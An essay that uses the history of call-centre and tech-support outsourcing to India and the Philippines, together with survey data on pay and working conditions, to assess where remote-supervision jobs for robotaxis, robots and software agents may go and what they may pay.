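# Outsourced call-centre and tech-support work as a precedent for jobs supervising automated systems remotely

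## Remote supervision jobs and the comparison with call centres

Remote supervision is paid work in which a person watches, advises or corrects one or more automated systems from a distance. When robotaxis, shop robots and software agents get stuck, they depend on these workers, some of whom are in the Philippines while the machines run in Japan or the United States. Customer support has a similar geography. From the 1970s, companies gathered it into central offices, handed much of it to other firms, and moved part of it abroad, chiefly to India and the Philippines. If the new jobs are similar enough to the old ones, the history of call centres is evidence about where the new jobs will be, how many there will be and what they will pay.

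A request for help typically starts when a car cannot continue. In an example that Butron (2022) illustrated for the robotaxi developer Motional in *A Path Forward*, another vehicle is stuck in an intersection and blocks the robotaxi's route. When it is clear that the vehicle will not move, the robotaxi's software connects to a support centre. A worker there views the scene on a screen and draws a line around the obstruction for the car to follow. According to Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023), drawing the line takes seconds, and the software has often already worked out several routes and needs a person to choose one. The car checks the route again before moving, since a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb. If the route is no longer safe, the car stays where it is and the worker tries another.

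Many requests for remote help are small. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes across oddly placed cones at a construction site and needs a person to confirm which lane the cones close. The worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, view a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind both.

### The forms of the work

All of these are cases of remote assistance, in which a person answers an automated system's request for advice and the system keeps control of its own movements or actions. Some answers are a single word. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped opposite a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", but the bus had its stop arms out, and the car drove past it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading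 Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident.

Developers say their vehicles are safe without remote advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck pulls safely off the road by itself. This does not address wrong answers, such as the one the car accepted in the Austin case.

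In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person controls the vehicle or robot directly. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) describes the usual equipment as a steering wheel, pedals and several monitors showing live video. Remote driving needs a far better connection than remote assistance, which can run over ordinary mobile networks. Some jobs include both. Tesla's staff normally give advice or simple commands. As a last resort, they may drive a car themselves, according to Tesla's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven American developers in February 2026. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10.

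Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the industry puts too much weight on whether a remote worker steers the vehicle. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he lists decisions that an assistant might make without steering, such as reading an unclear traffic signal or judging whether a shape in the road is a person, and argues that what matters is whether the answer can hurt somebody. This is persuasive as a point about safety, and the school bus case supports it. But steering still matters a good deal for the location and number of jobs, because a remote driver must stay with one machine for as long as it moves and is affected by every short delay in the connection.

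Robots that handle goods need a third kind of help, recovery after an error. The Tokyo company Telexistence makes robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. When one drops a can, a worker in Manila puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help retrieve it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* puts the failure rate at about 4%. The worker controls the robot directly, as in remote driving, but only for short periods.

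The last form is the supervision of software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or processing refunds. A person may review what the agent proposes before it takes effect, or take over a case that the agent cannot finish. Nothing physical moves, so a delay of a second rarely matters. Robotaxi work can also become more like this. Butron expected that a model trained on the lines workers had drawn would eventually suggest the route, leaving the worker to approve it.

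Real centres combine remote assistance and remote driving with other tasks. An industry list that Koopman reproduces also includes customer support and dealing with the police, and Tesla's assistants talk to passengers who request help. Answering customers' calls is therefore part of the job, as it is in a call centre.

### Outsourcing and offshoring

Outsourcing means paying another firm to do work that a company used to do itself, whether at home or abroad. Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to another firm or to the company's own office there. A company's own offshore office is called a captive centre. A firm that runs support centres for other firms is a subcontractor, and its industry is called business process outsourcing (BPO).

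Tesla has neither outsourced nor offshored its remote assistance, which its own employees do in Austin and Palo Alto. If it hired a subcontractor in Ohio to do this work, it would be outsourcing without offshoring. Opening its own office in Manila, known as a captive centre, would be offshoring without outsourcing. Waymo has done both for part of its staff. It has assistants in the Philippines and oversees them through what its letter to the senator calls "vendor partners".

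The distinction matters to workers because outsourcing changes who employs them, and so who sets their pay and can end the contract, while offshoring changes which workers get the job and which country's law protects them. Writers on remote supervision do not always distinguish the two. Goodall uses "outsourcing" both for sending the work to countries with cheaper labour and for handing the hardest parts of driving from a computer to a human.

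### Who draws the comparison

The comparison with call centres is older than most remote supervision jobs. Goodall cites a 2017 Wired article about Nissan's self-driving plans with "Humans in Call Centers" in its title. In a brochure written when such robots were still some years from sale, Tokyo Metropolitan Government imagined convenience stores run by robots with operators in foreign countries, where different time zones would let the shops stay open around the clock.

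Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, gives the example of a licensed driver in India who monitors five automated taxis in the United States and steps in on request. He used a staffing formula from call centres and the prices of one call-centre provider, which charged $22 to $28 an hour for a dedicated agent in North America and $8 to $15 elsewhere. These prices include the provider's overheads and profit, so the workers earn less. Goodall was still cautious about taxis, because American taxi drivers earned a median of only $12.49 an hour and replacing each of them with one remote driver abroad would save little. He saw more scope for savings in heavy trucks, whose drivers earned $21 an hour.

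In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) surveyed the plans of regulators and start-ups, described the common idea as "essentially a call center for driverless cars", and calculated how many people such a centre would need. They preferred a different design, called look-ahead assistance. A car approaching an uncertain spot sends its situation in advance, a computer simulates many ways the next moments might go, and many workers each respond to one of these scenarios. A single car therefore occupies many workers at once, which telephone helplines don't have to plan for.

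In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), the economist Richard Baldwin argued that service workers in rich countries would compete with both software that does office tasks and "telemigrants", people abroad who work in those countries' offices through telecommunications. Remote supervision doesn't fit this argument neatly, because the worker abroad and the machine share one job, and the worker would have no job if the machine never failed.

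People in the outsourcing business use the comparison to promise jobs. Juan Paolo Villonco, who runs Astro Robotics, the Philippine subcontractor whose staff control Telexistence's robots, told Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) that he hoped to put the country "on the map" for such work. He has an interest in saying so, as does a trade press that files the story under "AI jobs move offshore". Gadget Review's *Waymo's "Driverless" Cars Actually Phone Friends in the Philippines* makes the comparison as a joke at the industry's expense, calling the work "tech support for confused robots".

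Koopman uses the comparison with call centres as a warning. He argues that because companies say assistants bear no responsibility for safety, competition will push companies towards the cheapest labour that regulation allows. He imagines an untrained teenager on the other side of the world with a call-centre timer running down. Present practice matches only part of this. According to its letter, Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, but it also requires driving licences and drug tests and retrains all assistants every six months. The standards of 2026 cannot refute Koopman's claim, because it is about what happens once fleets are large and rivals undercut each other.

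Woodcock (2022), a labour researcher who has done fieldwork in a British call centre, treats call centres as the forerunner of delivery and ride-hailing platforms in *Artificial intelligence at work*. Once telephones and computers were joined, software set the pace of calls and recorded every one, although managers still needed human supervisors to use the data. Woodcock was writing about people managed by software and did not discuss people who supervise machines, but the robotaxi letters describe similar methods. Tesla's assistants connect only to the cars that software assigns them, and May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company, records its assistants' screens throughout the shift. Both companies employ these people directly in the United States, so such control does not depend on outsourcing or distance.

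The main alternative comparison is with dispatchers. Aurora likens its assistants to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. Markey compared Waymo's assistants to aircraft dispatchers, but Waymo objected. An aircraft dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's assistants, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), watch no vehicle continuously and respond only to specific requests. Waymo did not suggest the call centre as an alternative, but call centres also use a pool of agents who each take the next request. The distinction affects staffing, because the number of workers has to rise with the number of vehicles if they watch continuously, but with the number of requests if they only respond. In the second case, support staff can shrink while the fleet grows, if total requests fall.

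Two further objections accept that the work is remote but dispute what follows from that. The newsletter Changing Lanes stresses that the assistant offers guidance while the car's software remains the driver, so the human's part is smaller than talk of remote operators implies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues instead that assistants have real power over vehicles, and that placing them abroad adds delay, exposes data to foreign law and lets people without American licences influence American traffic. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies that placed assistants abroad.

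### What a precedent has to share

None of these authors explains what would make the call centre a good guide. Similar daily routines, such as wearing headsets and working through queues, are weak evidence about where jobs go. The precedent is informative to the extent that the new work shares the six features that let support jobs move and grow in number. A given form of remote supervision may have only some of them.

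- The work can be delivered over a wire. Whatever the worker must see, and whatever the worker sends back, has to fit through a network connection with tolerable latency, which is the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance on the worker's screen, or the reverse.

- It divides into short requests. A worker who finishes with one machine in seconds or minutes can turn to any other, so one centre can serve many places.

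- Newcomers can learn it in weeks, which lets an employer staff a new site quickly. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility starts its recruits with a course of several days but strongly prefers people with a degree in a related field.

- It is cheaper elsewhere, by enough to repay the trouble of moving. The number of machines per worker matters here. At the middle of Goodall's price ranges, $25 and $11.50 an hour, moving abroad saves $13.50 an hour for each taxi that has its own remote driver. With five taxis to a worker it saves $2.70 per taxi.

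- The law lets it move. A rule that assistants must hold a local licence, or be in the same country as the vehicle, can outweigh any difference in wages.

- Its volume is growing. The number of requests is the number of machines multiplied by the requests each one makes, and developers are trying to raise the first figure and lower the second. At Motional, help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in early 2026. Those are shares, and the total may have gone either way. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants step in.

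## How support work was centralised, subcontracted and moved abroad

In the 1970s support work was hard to move because customer records were on paper. Victoria Kintzer, who answered residential customers' calls for Bell of Pennsylvania, kept the records for one local telephone exchange in a cabinet beside her desk. If a caller lived in the next exchange, she walked to a colleague's cabinet to fetch the file. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace* (Goldman, 2021), a history of call-centre workers in the Bell telephone companies, contrasts this with her job in 1994. By then software sent sales calls to her headset one after another, routed billing questions to a separate queue of lower-paid staff, and put scripts on her screen. She still worked for the same company, but her job no longer depended on a cabinet in a particular office.

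Companies first gathered call-centre and tech-support work into large centres. They then moved the centres to cheaper parts of the same country or subcontracted the work, and later sent some of it abroad. These stages overlapped, and many companies never sent work abroad.

### Centralisation

Centralising support work relied on the automatic call distributor, a machine that passes each incoming call to an available agent. Call Centre Helper's *The History of the Call Centre* describes one that the Birmingham Press and Mail installed in 1965, adapted from an office switchboard. It dismisses as "marketing baloney" the industry's usual story that Rockwell built the first in 1973, for Continental Airlines' booking lines. GlobalSpec's *A Practical Guide to Call Center Technology* dates the Continental machine to 1972 and says only that it was the first under computer control. Airlines had already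 been buying electromechanical distributors from the Bell System. The two accounts are compatible if the computer control was the new part.

In 1972, British Gas and Barclaycard each installed a system for answering customers' calls centrally. The British Gas system, in Wales, could handle 20,000 calls a week. Customers in Aberystwyth, on the west coast, at first found it strange to describe their problems to somebody in Wrexham, near the English border. Barclaycard's call distributor in Northampton dealt with up to 72 enquiries in turn, and Barclaycard's agents could look up any of 1.6 million customers on microfiche kept in the same building. Barclaycard's competitor Access put its customer records on a computer.

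Free calls removed another reason to keep support local. American companies could offer toll-free numbers from 1967 and British ones from 1985, so calling a distant office cost customers no more than calling a near one. Some new firms then did without local offices. Direct Line sold insurance entirely by telephone from 1985, and First Direct opened as a telephone bank in 1989. Older banks later set up call centres too. TSB linked two centres of 300 seats each, in Glasgow and Newport, and used software to send each call to the most suitable adviser at either site.

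British call centres employed 800,000 people by 2003, up 250% since 1995, according to Call Centre Helper. The figure depends heavily on who counts as a call-centre worker. *Off-shoring in the contact centre industry and employment in the North West* (Peck and Cabras, 2009) discusses an estimate from the government's household survey that is about half as large. By either estimate, call-centre work had become a large occupation before much of it moved abroad.

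### Cheaper regions and subcontractors

American companies had been moving paperwork out of expensive cities since the 1960s. They favoured small Midwestern towns, where wages were lower, unions weaker and accents neutral. *The Next Wave of Globalization* (Dossani and Kenney, 2006), a study of office work's later move to India that drew on three rounds of interviews there between 2003 and 2005, describes these earlier moves. It puts the savings from moving within the United States at 20 to 30%, counting land and labour, but companies soon ran out of people to hire in a small town.

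Local governments helped decide where the centres went. Of 472 American sites surveyed for *The U.S. Call Center Industry 2004* (Batt, Doellgast and Kwon, 2004), 42% had received at least one public incentive, such as a tax break or a loan. In the North East of England, development agencies sought to attract call centres to replace disappearing factory jobs (Richardson, Belt and Marshall, *Taking Calls to Newcastle*, 2000).

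Before a company could hand the work to a subcontractor, it had to write down, step by step, what its staff did. Managers who had been reorganising office work since the early 1990s had often done this already. Standard software also made subcontracting easier. When every company ran its own system, a subcontractor had to retrain workers for each client. Many companies later adopted the same few packages for customer records and accounts, partly because fear of the millennium bug led them to replace old systems. Workers could then use the same training for different clients. A subcontractor could also pool calls from several clients, so it needed less spare capacity for busy hours.

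Even so, subcontractors ran only 14% of the American centres in the 2004 survey. Workers' resistance was one obstacle to outsourcing. Goldman recounts how, around 2000, the Communications Workers of America failed to stop outsourcing at AT&T but blocked it at Bell Atlantic. Both companies had grown out of the same telephone monopoly and ran similar automated centres, so technology cannot explain the different outcomes.

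### What made offshoring possible

Companies sent small amounts of work abroad well before the Indian boom. In the 1980s some American companies moved credit-card processing and a little telephone work to the Caribbean and Latin America. *Lift and Shift* (Dossani and Kenney, 2003) reports that airlines flew used ticket stubs to Ireland or India for processing. Ireland then used tax breaks and a well-trained workforce to attract call centres serving Europe. The United States lost few jobs to these moves for a country of its size.

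Telephone calls to India were once expensive and often of poor quality. Texas Instruments began writing software in Bangalore in 1986 after the government guaranteed it satellite capacity, a guarantee ordinary firms did not have. India began opening its state telephone monopoly to private carriers in 1999. At about the same time, carriers elsewhere laid far more undersea fibre than they could fill once the internet boom ended, and prices collapsed. India's submarine cable capacity grew from 31 gigabits per second in 2001 to 541 by the end of 2004 (Kenney and Dossani 2006, *Digitizing services*). By 2003 a toll-free call answered in India cost little more than one answered in the United States.

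India also had a supply of English-speaking graduates with few good alternatives. Many call-centre recruits held degrees in commerce or social science, fields whose graduates had suffered high unemployment, and a beginner in a large city earned about $2,400 a year. A city such as Mumbai could staff a centre of thousands, which no Midwestern town could do. Indian law exempted the industry's profits from tax. Dossani and Kenney (2003), in *Went for Cost, Stayed for Quality?*, estimated what a client paid for an hour of an agent's time in 2002:

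| Cost per hour | Kansas City | Mumbai |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $10.00 | $1.50 |
| Equipment and other costs | $0.39 | $0.56 |
| Supplier's mark-up | $2.08 | $2.06 |
| Price to the client | $12.47 | $4.12 |

The mark-up was 20% in Kansas City and 100% in Mumbai, but the two were almost equal in dollars, so the client saved nearly all of the $8.50 difference in wages. The journal version of the study, *Lift and Shift*, uses the same wages with a 50% mark-up in Kansas City and somewhat cheaper equipment, giving totals of $15.30 in Kansas City and $3.66 in Mumbai. These estimates are rough, but no reasonable choice of mark-up would eliminate the difference.

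Wages in India had long been low, but companies also needed to believe that moving work there was safe. India's software exporters had already shown American clients that they could deliver. Quality certificates and back-up generators gave some reassurance, and prominent executives such as Jack Welch of General Electric publicly recommended offshoring. Falling profits after 2000 gave companies a further reason to move. According to Dossani and Kenney, offshoring went from an exotic and risky strategy to a routine business decision in less than six years.

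### Captive centres and then subcontractors in India

American Express opened the first foreign back office in India in 1993. British Airways followed in 1996 and General Electric in 1997 or 1998 (Dossani and Kenney give both dates). All three offices were captive centres, owned by the companies they served. These companies already did business in India, so they had local managers who knew how to hire staff and deal with officials. A captive centre also had a guaranteed customer and kept sensitive records inside the company. General Electric employed more than 12,000 people in its Indian centres by 2003 and was saving $340 million a year, according to an industry report that Dossani and Kenney cite.

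Independent Indian firms appeared in the late 1990s, some backed by venture capital. Several had planned to answer emails for American internet companies. When those clients failed, the firms turned to telephone calls, where the market was much larger. Relying on a few clients made them vulnerable. EXL Service, then the largest of the independents, had more than 800 seats assigned to the American insurer Conseco, which filed for bankruptcy in December 2002. By the following April, only 175 employees still worked on the account.

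The big Western subcontractors were the last to arrive in India. They had first opened centres in Canada, the Caribbean and Latin America, and moved into India from 2001 largely because captive centres and Indian firms were undercutting them. Convergys, one of the largest, opened in New Delhi in late 2001 and employed more than 10,000 Indians by February 2005. Sykes announced in February 2003 that it was closing sites in the United States and Europe, with the loss of 1,800 seats, while its Indian subsidiary was due to reach 1,200 seats by the end of the year.

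Many large companies moved work to their own offices in India before outsourcing it there. Once they had learned to run the work from these offices, some decided they did not need to own them. British Airways sold control of its Indian centre in 2002, and the centre became the subcontractor WNS. General Electric turned its centres into a separate firm, Genpact, which could also serve other companies. Call-centre work was especially easy to outsource because agents had little need to consult colleagues elsewhere in the company.

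Work moved abroad quickly. According to the Indian trade association, the number of people in India doing office work for foreign customers rose from about 106,000 in March 2002 to 171,500 a year later. A simple operation, such as a centre making sales calls, could move within a month, while complicated back-office work could take a year.

Much of this account relies on Dossani and Kenney's 2003 interviews with managers at 46 firms, which employed about 40% of the industry's workers. They asked the trade association and a government technology agency to choose a representative sample, then added more large firms. The interviews are good evidence of when firms arrived and how they organised themselves, but weaker evidence of savings and quality, because the managers had a stake in the business. Dossani and Kenney wrote that nobody could independently verify what managers said about either.

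### The rise of the Philippines

In the same study, Dossani and Kenney listed the Philippines among the countries whose labour forces were too small to rival India, though they also thought it the only strong competitor and worried about its political stability. By about 2010 the Philippines had overtaken India in call-centre employment. According to industry estimates from 2011, the Philippines had about 400,000 agents and India about 350,000. The exact year the Philippines moved ahead is uncertain because the trade bodies that produced these figures had to decide which jobs to count. India remained well ahead in outsourced office and software work as a whole.

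Earlier government policies had made the Philippines more attractive to call-centre companies. The government began breaking up the dominant telephone company's monopoly in 1993. A 1995 law created economic zones whose tenants received income-tax holidays, and the authorities later extended zone status to office parks and single buildings, so a call centre in central Manila could qualify. Western subcontractors began opening centres in the country in about 2000.

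The Philippines probably did better than India at telephone work in particular because of language. Taxes and cables do not explain the difference, since India had both. The United States governed the islands for almost half a century and left behind schools that taught in English, and American callers generally found Filipino agents easy to understand. Dossani and Kenney had already noted that talking with retail customers required a skill that might be weaker in India than technical knowledge. If so, any country with similar wages and slightly more familiar English could compete for a large market, even with a tenth of India's population. By 2015 the Philippine outsourcing industry, including back-office work, employed more than a million people.

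In remote supervision, an assistant who draws a route for a car does not need to talk much, so the conversational skills that took telephone work to Manila may matter less. They would matter more where the same person also has to calm a passenger.

### Technical support and its tiers

Technical support was easier to divide than most customer service, because help desks sort problems by difficulty. A first-tier agent records the fault and works through a script, often a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question. If the script fails, the case goes to a second-tier technician, who has more time and may control the customer's computer remotely. Third-tier specialists can consult the product's designers or change the product itself. A company can divide the work between firms or countries at each handover, provided that the written record is passed on with the case.

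Companies put recorded menus and other automated systems below the first tier of support. *Offshoring Call Centers for Emerging Markets* (Gião and Oliveira Júnior, 2007) quotes a 2005 American estimate that a call cost $3.50 to $4.00 with a live agent and $0.30 with an automated system. At those prices, automated systems could replace even cheap foreign agents on the simplest calls.

Routine work generally moved first. According to Gião and Oliveira Júnior's summary, Phil Taylor and Peter Bain studied call centres in Scotland and found 22 companies that had sent telephone services abroad, mostly repetitive, low-value work, but also saw a trend towards moving more complex IT help desks. Companies had a stronger reason to keep specialist support at home, because its staff worked closely with product designers. That reason weakened as companies began designing products in India as well.

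Dossani and Kenney doubted that the difficulty of support work was the right guide to how easily it could move abroad. They suggested that complex support for a corporate client might move more easily than simple support for a household, because the client's technician and the Indian engineer shared a technical vocabulary, whereas a household needed patience and small talk. The argument is plausible, but the computer maker Dell provided a counterexample within months.

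### Work brought back

Dell opened its Indian call centre in the spring of 2001. Customers objected to strong accents and scripted answers, according to News On 6's *Amid complaints, Dell will stop using Indian tech support for corporate customers* (2003). In November 2003, after what the Los Angeles Times' *Dell Returns Corporate Tech Support to the U.S* (2003) describes as "an onslaught of complaints", Dell stopped sending American corporate customers' calls there. Calls about Optiplex desktops and Latitude notebooks went to Texas, Idaho and Tennessee instead. Some home computer owners' calls still went to Bangalore.

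Dell brought back the business support that Dossani and Kenney expected to work well from abroad, and left household calls in India. The most likely reason is commercial, since a company that buys computers by the hundred can take its next order elsewhere, and a supplier will pay more to keep its business. The complaint about scripts also had little to do with India, because customers who are tired of reading out the lights on a machine would feel the same with an agent in Idaho.

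Dell's return of support calls to the US was also smaller than the headlines implied. In Computerworld's *Dell shifts some support calls to US after complaints*, Dell's spokesman said that corporate customers disliked the level of support and that the company had made adjustments "in the normal course of business". He told Network Computing that it was a "small process change" with no effect on employment in either country. In Rediff's *Dell denies moving Bangalore jobs to US* (2003), Dell India denied moving any work and said that its centres in Bangalore and Hyderabad employed more than 2,000 people. These statements are consistent if Dell redirected one group of callers and gave its Indian staff other work. By April 2005, Dell had 10,000 employees in India.

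Other companies withdrew more fully. General Electric moved some appliance calls to India and then returned them to the Phoenix area, according to Stanford FSI's *Rafiq Dossani comments on U.S. business process outsourcing*. The British retailer Shop Direct opened a trial centre in Bangalore in 2002, found the service below its standard, and went back to its six British sites. Peck and Cabras, who describe the Shop Direct case, add that companies dislike publicising such reversals because they look like failures. There were therefore probably more reversals than the record shows.

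The British trade department offered a partial explanation in a 2004 report, cited by Peck and Cabras, that put the savings from offshoring at up to 12%, far below the 40% or more that Dossani and Kenney heard in India. In some cases British agents answered as many as 25% more calls, and they more often solved the problem the first time. At the Mumbai prices above, the difference in call volume alone would not have justified bringing work home. If an agent in Kansas City handles 25% more calls, the equivalent Indian work costs $5.15 instead of $4.12, still less than half the American price. The rest had to come from repeat calls, management across time zones and lost customers, which are harder to measure.

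Some British companies used their domestic call centres as a selling point. In 2007, NatWest ran a campaign promising customers that they would speak to somebody in the United Kingdom. Contact-centre jobs in the UK had continued to grow. Consultants estimated that contact-centre employment in North West England rose by 8.7% in 2004, which one executive had proclaimed "the year of the off-shore contact centre".

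### From many subcontractors to a few

In 2003 Dossani and Kenney counted seven kinds of organisation doing this work in India and expected several to survive. They also expected, correctly, that larger firms would buy some of the independents. IBM bought Daksh, one of the leading Indian independents, in 2004. A decade later it sold its customer-care business, including the Daksh operation, to Concentrix, an American subcontractor. In 2018 Concentrix bought Convergys, and the French firm Teleperformance bought Intelenet, which had begun as a joint venture of the Indian software company TCS. Sitel bought Sykes in 2021 and now trades as Foundever.

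The largest mergers came in 2023, when Teleperformance took over Majorel and Concentrix combined with Webhelp. Each buyer then had more than 400,000 employees. Many smaller subcontractors remained, but a big company that wanted one supplier in many countries had few choices.

Large subcontractors had several advantages. A subcontractor with many clients suffered less from losing one, whereas EXL stopped growing for some months after Conseco went bankrupt. Centres in several countries gave clients some protection against a storm or a power cut, and let a supplier offer cheap foreign agents alongside more expensive ones nearer home. If one firm ran centres in both Ohio and Manila, a client could also move its calls between them by changing a contract, without building an office or finding a new supplier.

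A developer of robotaxis or robots that hires one of these firms might first contract for a centre close to the machines. When the contract came up for renewal, the supplier could propose moving the work somewhere cheaper, where it would already have staff and buildings.

### The order of events, and how far to trust it

If remote supervision followed the same course, a developer would begin with its own employees, working near its engineers while procedures were still changing every few weeks. It would then write the procedures down, gather the work into larger centres, and move some of these to cheaper towns or hand them to a subcontractor. Short, routine requests would go abroad next, perhaps at first to a centre the developer owned. Difficult cases, and those of customers with the power to complain, would stay longer. Software would take over the easiest requests wherever they were handled.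 After some bad experiences, the developer would bring part of the work back from abroad. Eventually, a few large subcontractors would serve most developers.

Current employers are at different stages of this process. Tesla is near the start because it employs its own assistants. Waymo and Telexistence already rely on subcontractors in the Philippines, even though Telexistence's robots are still new.

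Even call centres did not always follow this order. American Express was in India in 1993, two years before the British lender Halifax replaced its customer service department with a 35-seat call centre. First Direct had no branch desks, so it had no branch work to centralise. Most American centres in 2004 still belonged to the companies they served. Most of the studies cited here concern firms that moved their support work, so they offer little evidence about why other firms did not.

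The hundreds of companies that went to India watched General Electric, hired the same consultants and took advantage of the same glut of cable in the same recession, so their decisions were not independent. If India had kept its telephone monopoly for another ten years, the work might have gone first to the Philippines, or stayed longer in Canada and Ireland.

Companies in the 1990s had to wait for cheap cables, tax zones and experienced foreign managers, all of which are already available to robotaxi developers. This makes it easier to move remote assistance abroad quickly. It helps much less with remote driving, because more cable capacity does not shorten the distance a signal must travel between Manila and a car in Texas.

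## Surveys of call centres: location, pay and control

Surveys also cover companies that kept their support work at home. For *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007), a team of 45 researchers put the same questions to the managers of almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries. The centres employed 475,000 people in total. The survey ran from late 2002 to early 2006, while companies were moving support work to India.

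### How the researchers chose the centres

Most governments did not count call centres, so each national team started from the longest list it could find, usually the membership list of an employers' association. In Brazil, India, South Africa and South Korea, where postal and telephone surveys get few replies, researchers concentrated on a few cities and surveyed the centres that gave them access. Response rates ranged from 15% in the Netherlands to 100% in Israel.

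One senior manager answered the questionnaire for each centre, describing its largest group of agents. Holman and colleagues expected the results to make the industry look better than it was, because association members tend to be established companies and a badly run centre is unlikely to let academics study it. The figures on how closely supervisors watched agents are managers' estimates, because the questionnaire did not go to agents.

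The Philippines and Japan both had researchers in the network, but neither is among the 17 countries surveyed. The survey therefore has no data from either country in Telexistence's business, in which workers in Manila rescue robots in Japanese shops. Brazil also heavily influences figures counted by worker, because its 114 centres employed 122,590 people, a quarter of the total.

### Most centres served their own country

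Of the centres surveyed, 86% served customers in their own country, and almost a third of all centres served only a single locality or region. The other 14% mainly served foreign customers, but this share was much higher in India (73%), Ireland (37%) and Canada (35%). Canada rarely appeared in the offshoring debate, but it shared a language and time zones with the United States, its government paid for health care, and its dollar was cheap.

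Work that did cross borders mostly went to countries where the customers' language had long been spoken. French companies used call centres in Morocco, Spanish companies used centres in Latin America, and British and American companies used centres in other English-speaking countries. Most Indian centres were open around the clock, and agents serving American customers worked at night.

The 86% overstates how much work stayed in the customers' own country. It is a share of centres, so an office of 20 people in Denmark counts as much as a centre of 2,000 in Mumbai, and it omits the Philippines. But estimates of the workforce also suggest that most of the work stayed onshore. Holman and colleagues put the number of agents in 2005 at about 316,000 in India and 4 million in the United States. Even if every Indian agent had served American callers, agents in the United States would have outnumbered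 them by about 13 to one.

Cheap telephone lines were therefore not enough to move most of this work. Much of it stayed where it was because of language, which matters less for remote assistance.

### In-house centres and subcontractors

Subcontractors ran a third of the centres but employed 56% of the workers, because their centres were larger. Their jobs were also worse by nearly every measure in the survey:

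| | In-house | Subcontractor |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in a typical centre | 41 | 77 |
| Initial training | 20 days | 14 days |
| Time to become fully competent | 20 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Calls per agent per day | 65 | 80 |
| Monitoring and feedback | Monthly | Weekly |
| Centres where agents had little discretion | 35% | 48% |
| Centres with a union agreement | 41% | 29% |
| Staff leaving each year | 19% | 25% |

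A typical call lasted about 3 minutes 20 seconds in both in-house and subcontracted centres. Multiplying this by the number of calls per day gives roughly 3.6 hours a day on calls for an in-house agent and 4.4 for a subcontractor's agent. Subcontractors therefore got more work from each shift mainly by shortening the time between calls.

Subcontractors' agents earned 12% less than the typical agent in their country, and in-house agents earned 6% more. Holman and colleagues add these figures to get a gap of 18%, which they describe in one place as lower pay at subcontractors and in another as higher pay in-house. Subcontractors' pay was actually about 17% lower than in-house pay, based on the same two figures.

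The pay gap between in-house and subcontractors' agents varied widely between countries. In-house agents earned about 45% more in Spain and 16% more in the United States, while the two groups earned the same in South Africa. In India, in-house agents typically earned $2,667 a year and subcontractors' agents $2,311, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of 60 centres.

The size of the pay gap also depends on the kind of average used. Median pay at American subcontractors was 14% lower than at in-house centres. Batt and colleagues, reporting on the American part of the survey, used means, which a few well-paid centres can pull upwards. They found that agents at subcontractors earned a mean of $25,529 a year, 24% less than the $33,794 mean for all centres. Turnover was 51% at American subcontractors and 33% overall.

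### Whether subcontracting itself lowers pay

Subcontractors also did different work from in-house centres. They were more than twice as likely to do nothing but sales, and 41% of their centres mainly made outgoing calls, compared with 12% of in-house centres. American agents serving large businesses earned 23% more than those serving households, and union members earned 17.8% more than non-members, after Batt and colleagues allowed for industry, education and management practices. So a company that gives its simplest calls to a subcontractor with no union will see a pay gap even if subcontracting itself has no effect.

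In Germany, the pay gap for subcontractors and the pay gap for centres without a union agreement may be largely the same. Typical pay in both groups was $26,208, which suggests, but does not prove, that many centres belonged to both.

Batt and Nohara (2009), in *How Institutions and Business Strategies Affect Wages*, analysed 1,819 centres in 15 countries and concluded that outsourcing and customer type helped to explain pay differences within most countries. But data collected once from each centre do not track workers as they change employers, which makes it hard to separate the employer's effect on pay from the worker's.

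*Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (Dube and Kaplan, 2010) compares the pay of outsourced and directly employed janitors and security guards in the United States, using a government household survey from 1983 to 2000. Janitors working for contractors earned 14% less an hour than those employed directly by the building's occupier, and the gap for guards was 21%. After adjusting for age, education, union membership, part-time work and location, the gap was about 4.5% for janitors and about 20% for guards.

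The survey covered the same people twice, a year apart, and some had moved between a contractor and direct employment. When Dube and Kaplan compared the same person's pay in the two jobs, janitors earned 4 to 7% less with the contractor and guards earned 8 to 12% less. Between a third and a half of the original gap remained in this comparison, which was the strictest. Janitors employed by contractors were also less than half as likely to get health insurance through their employer.

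People who change jobs may be unusual, however. Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, avoided this problem by using German social security records. They looked for cases in which a large employer transferred a service, such as its canteen, to another firm and the same staff kept doing the work, most likely in the same building. They found about 1,000 such transfers in catering, cleaning, security and logistics. Pay fell by 10 to 15% compared with similar jobs that stayed in-house.

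One explanation for outsourced workers' lower pay is that they lose the premium that prosperous employers pay nearly everybody above the market rate. A company that paid its other staff 10% extra paid its cooks and cleaners about 8% extra. Companies that paid above the market rate were also more likely to outsource.

If call centres resemble these jobs, subcontracting alone might account for a pay cut of 5 to 10%, with the rest of the 17% gap due to different work and different workers. This is a rough guess by analogy. Goldschmidt and Schmieder left telephone operators out of their study because the occupation was shrinking and new technology might have changed the work, and they warned that the effects could be quite different for other tasks. Remote supervision has the same problem, since each software update can change what help the machines need.

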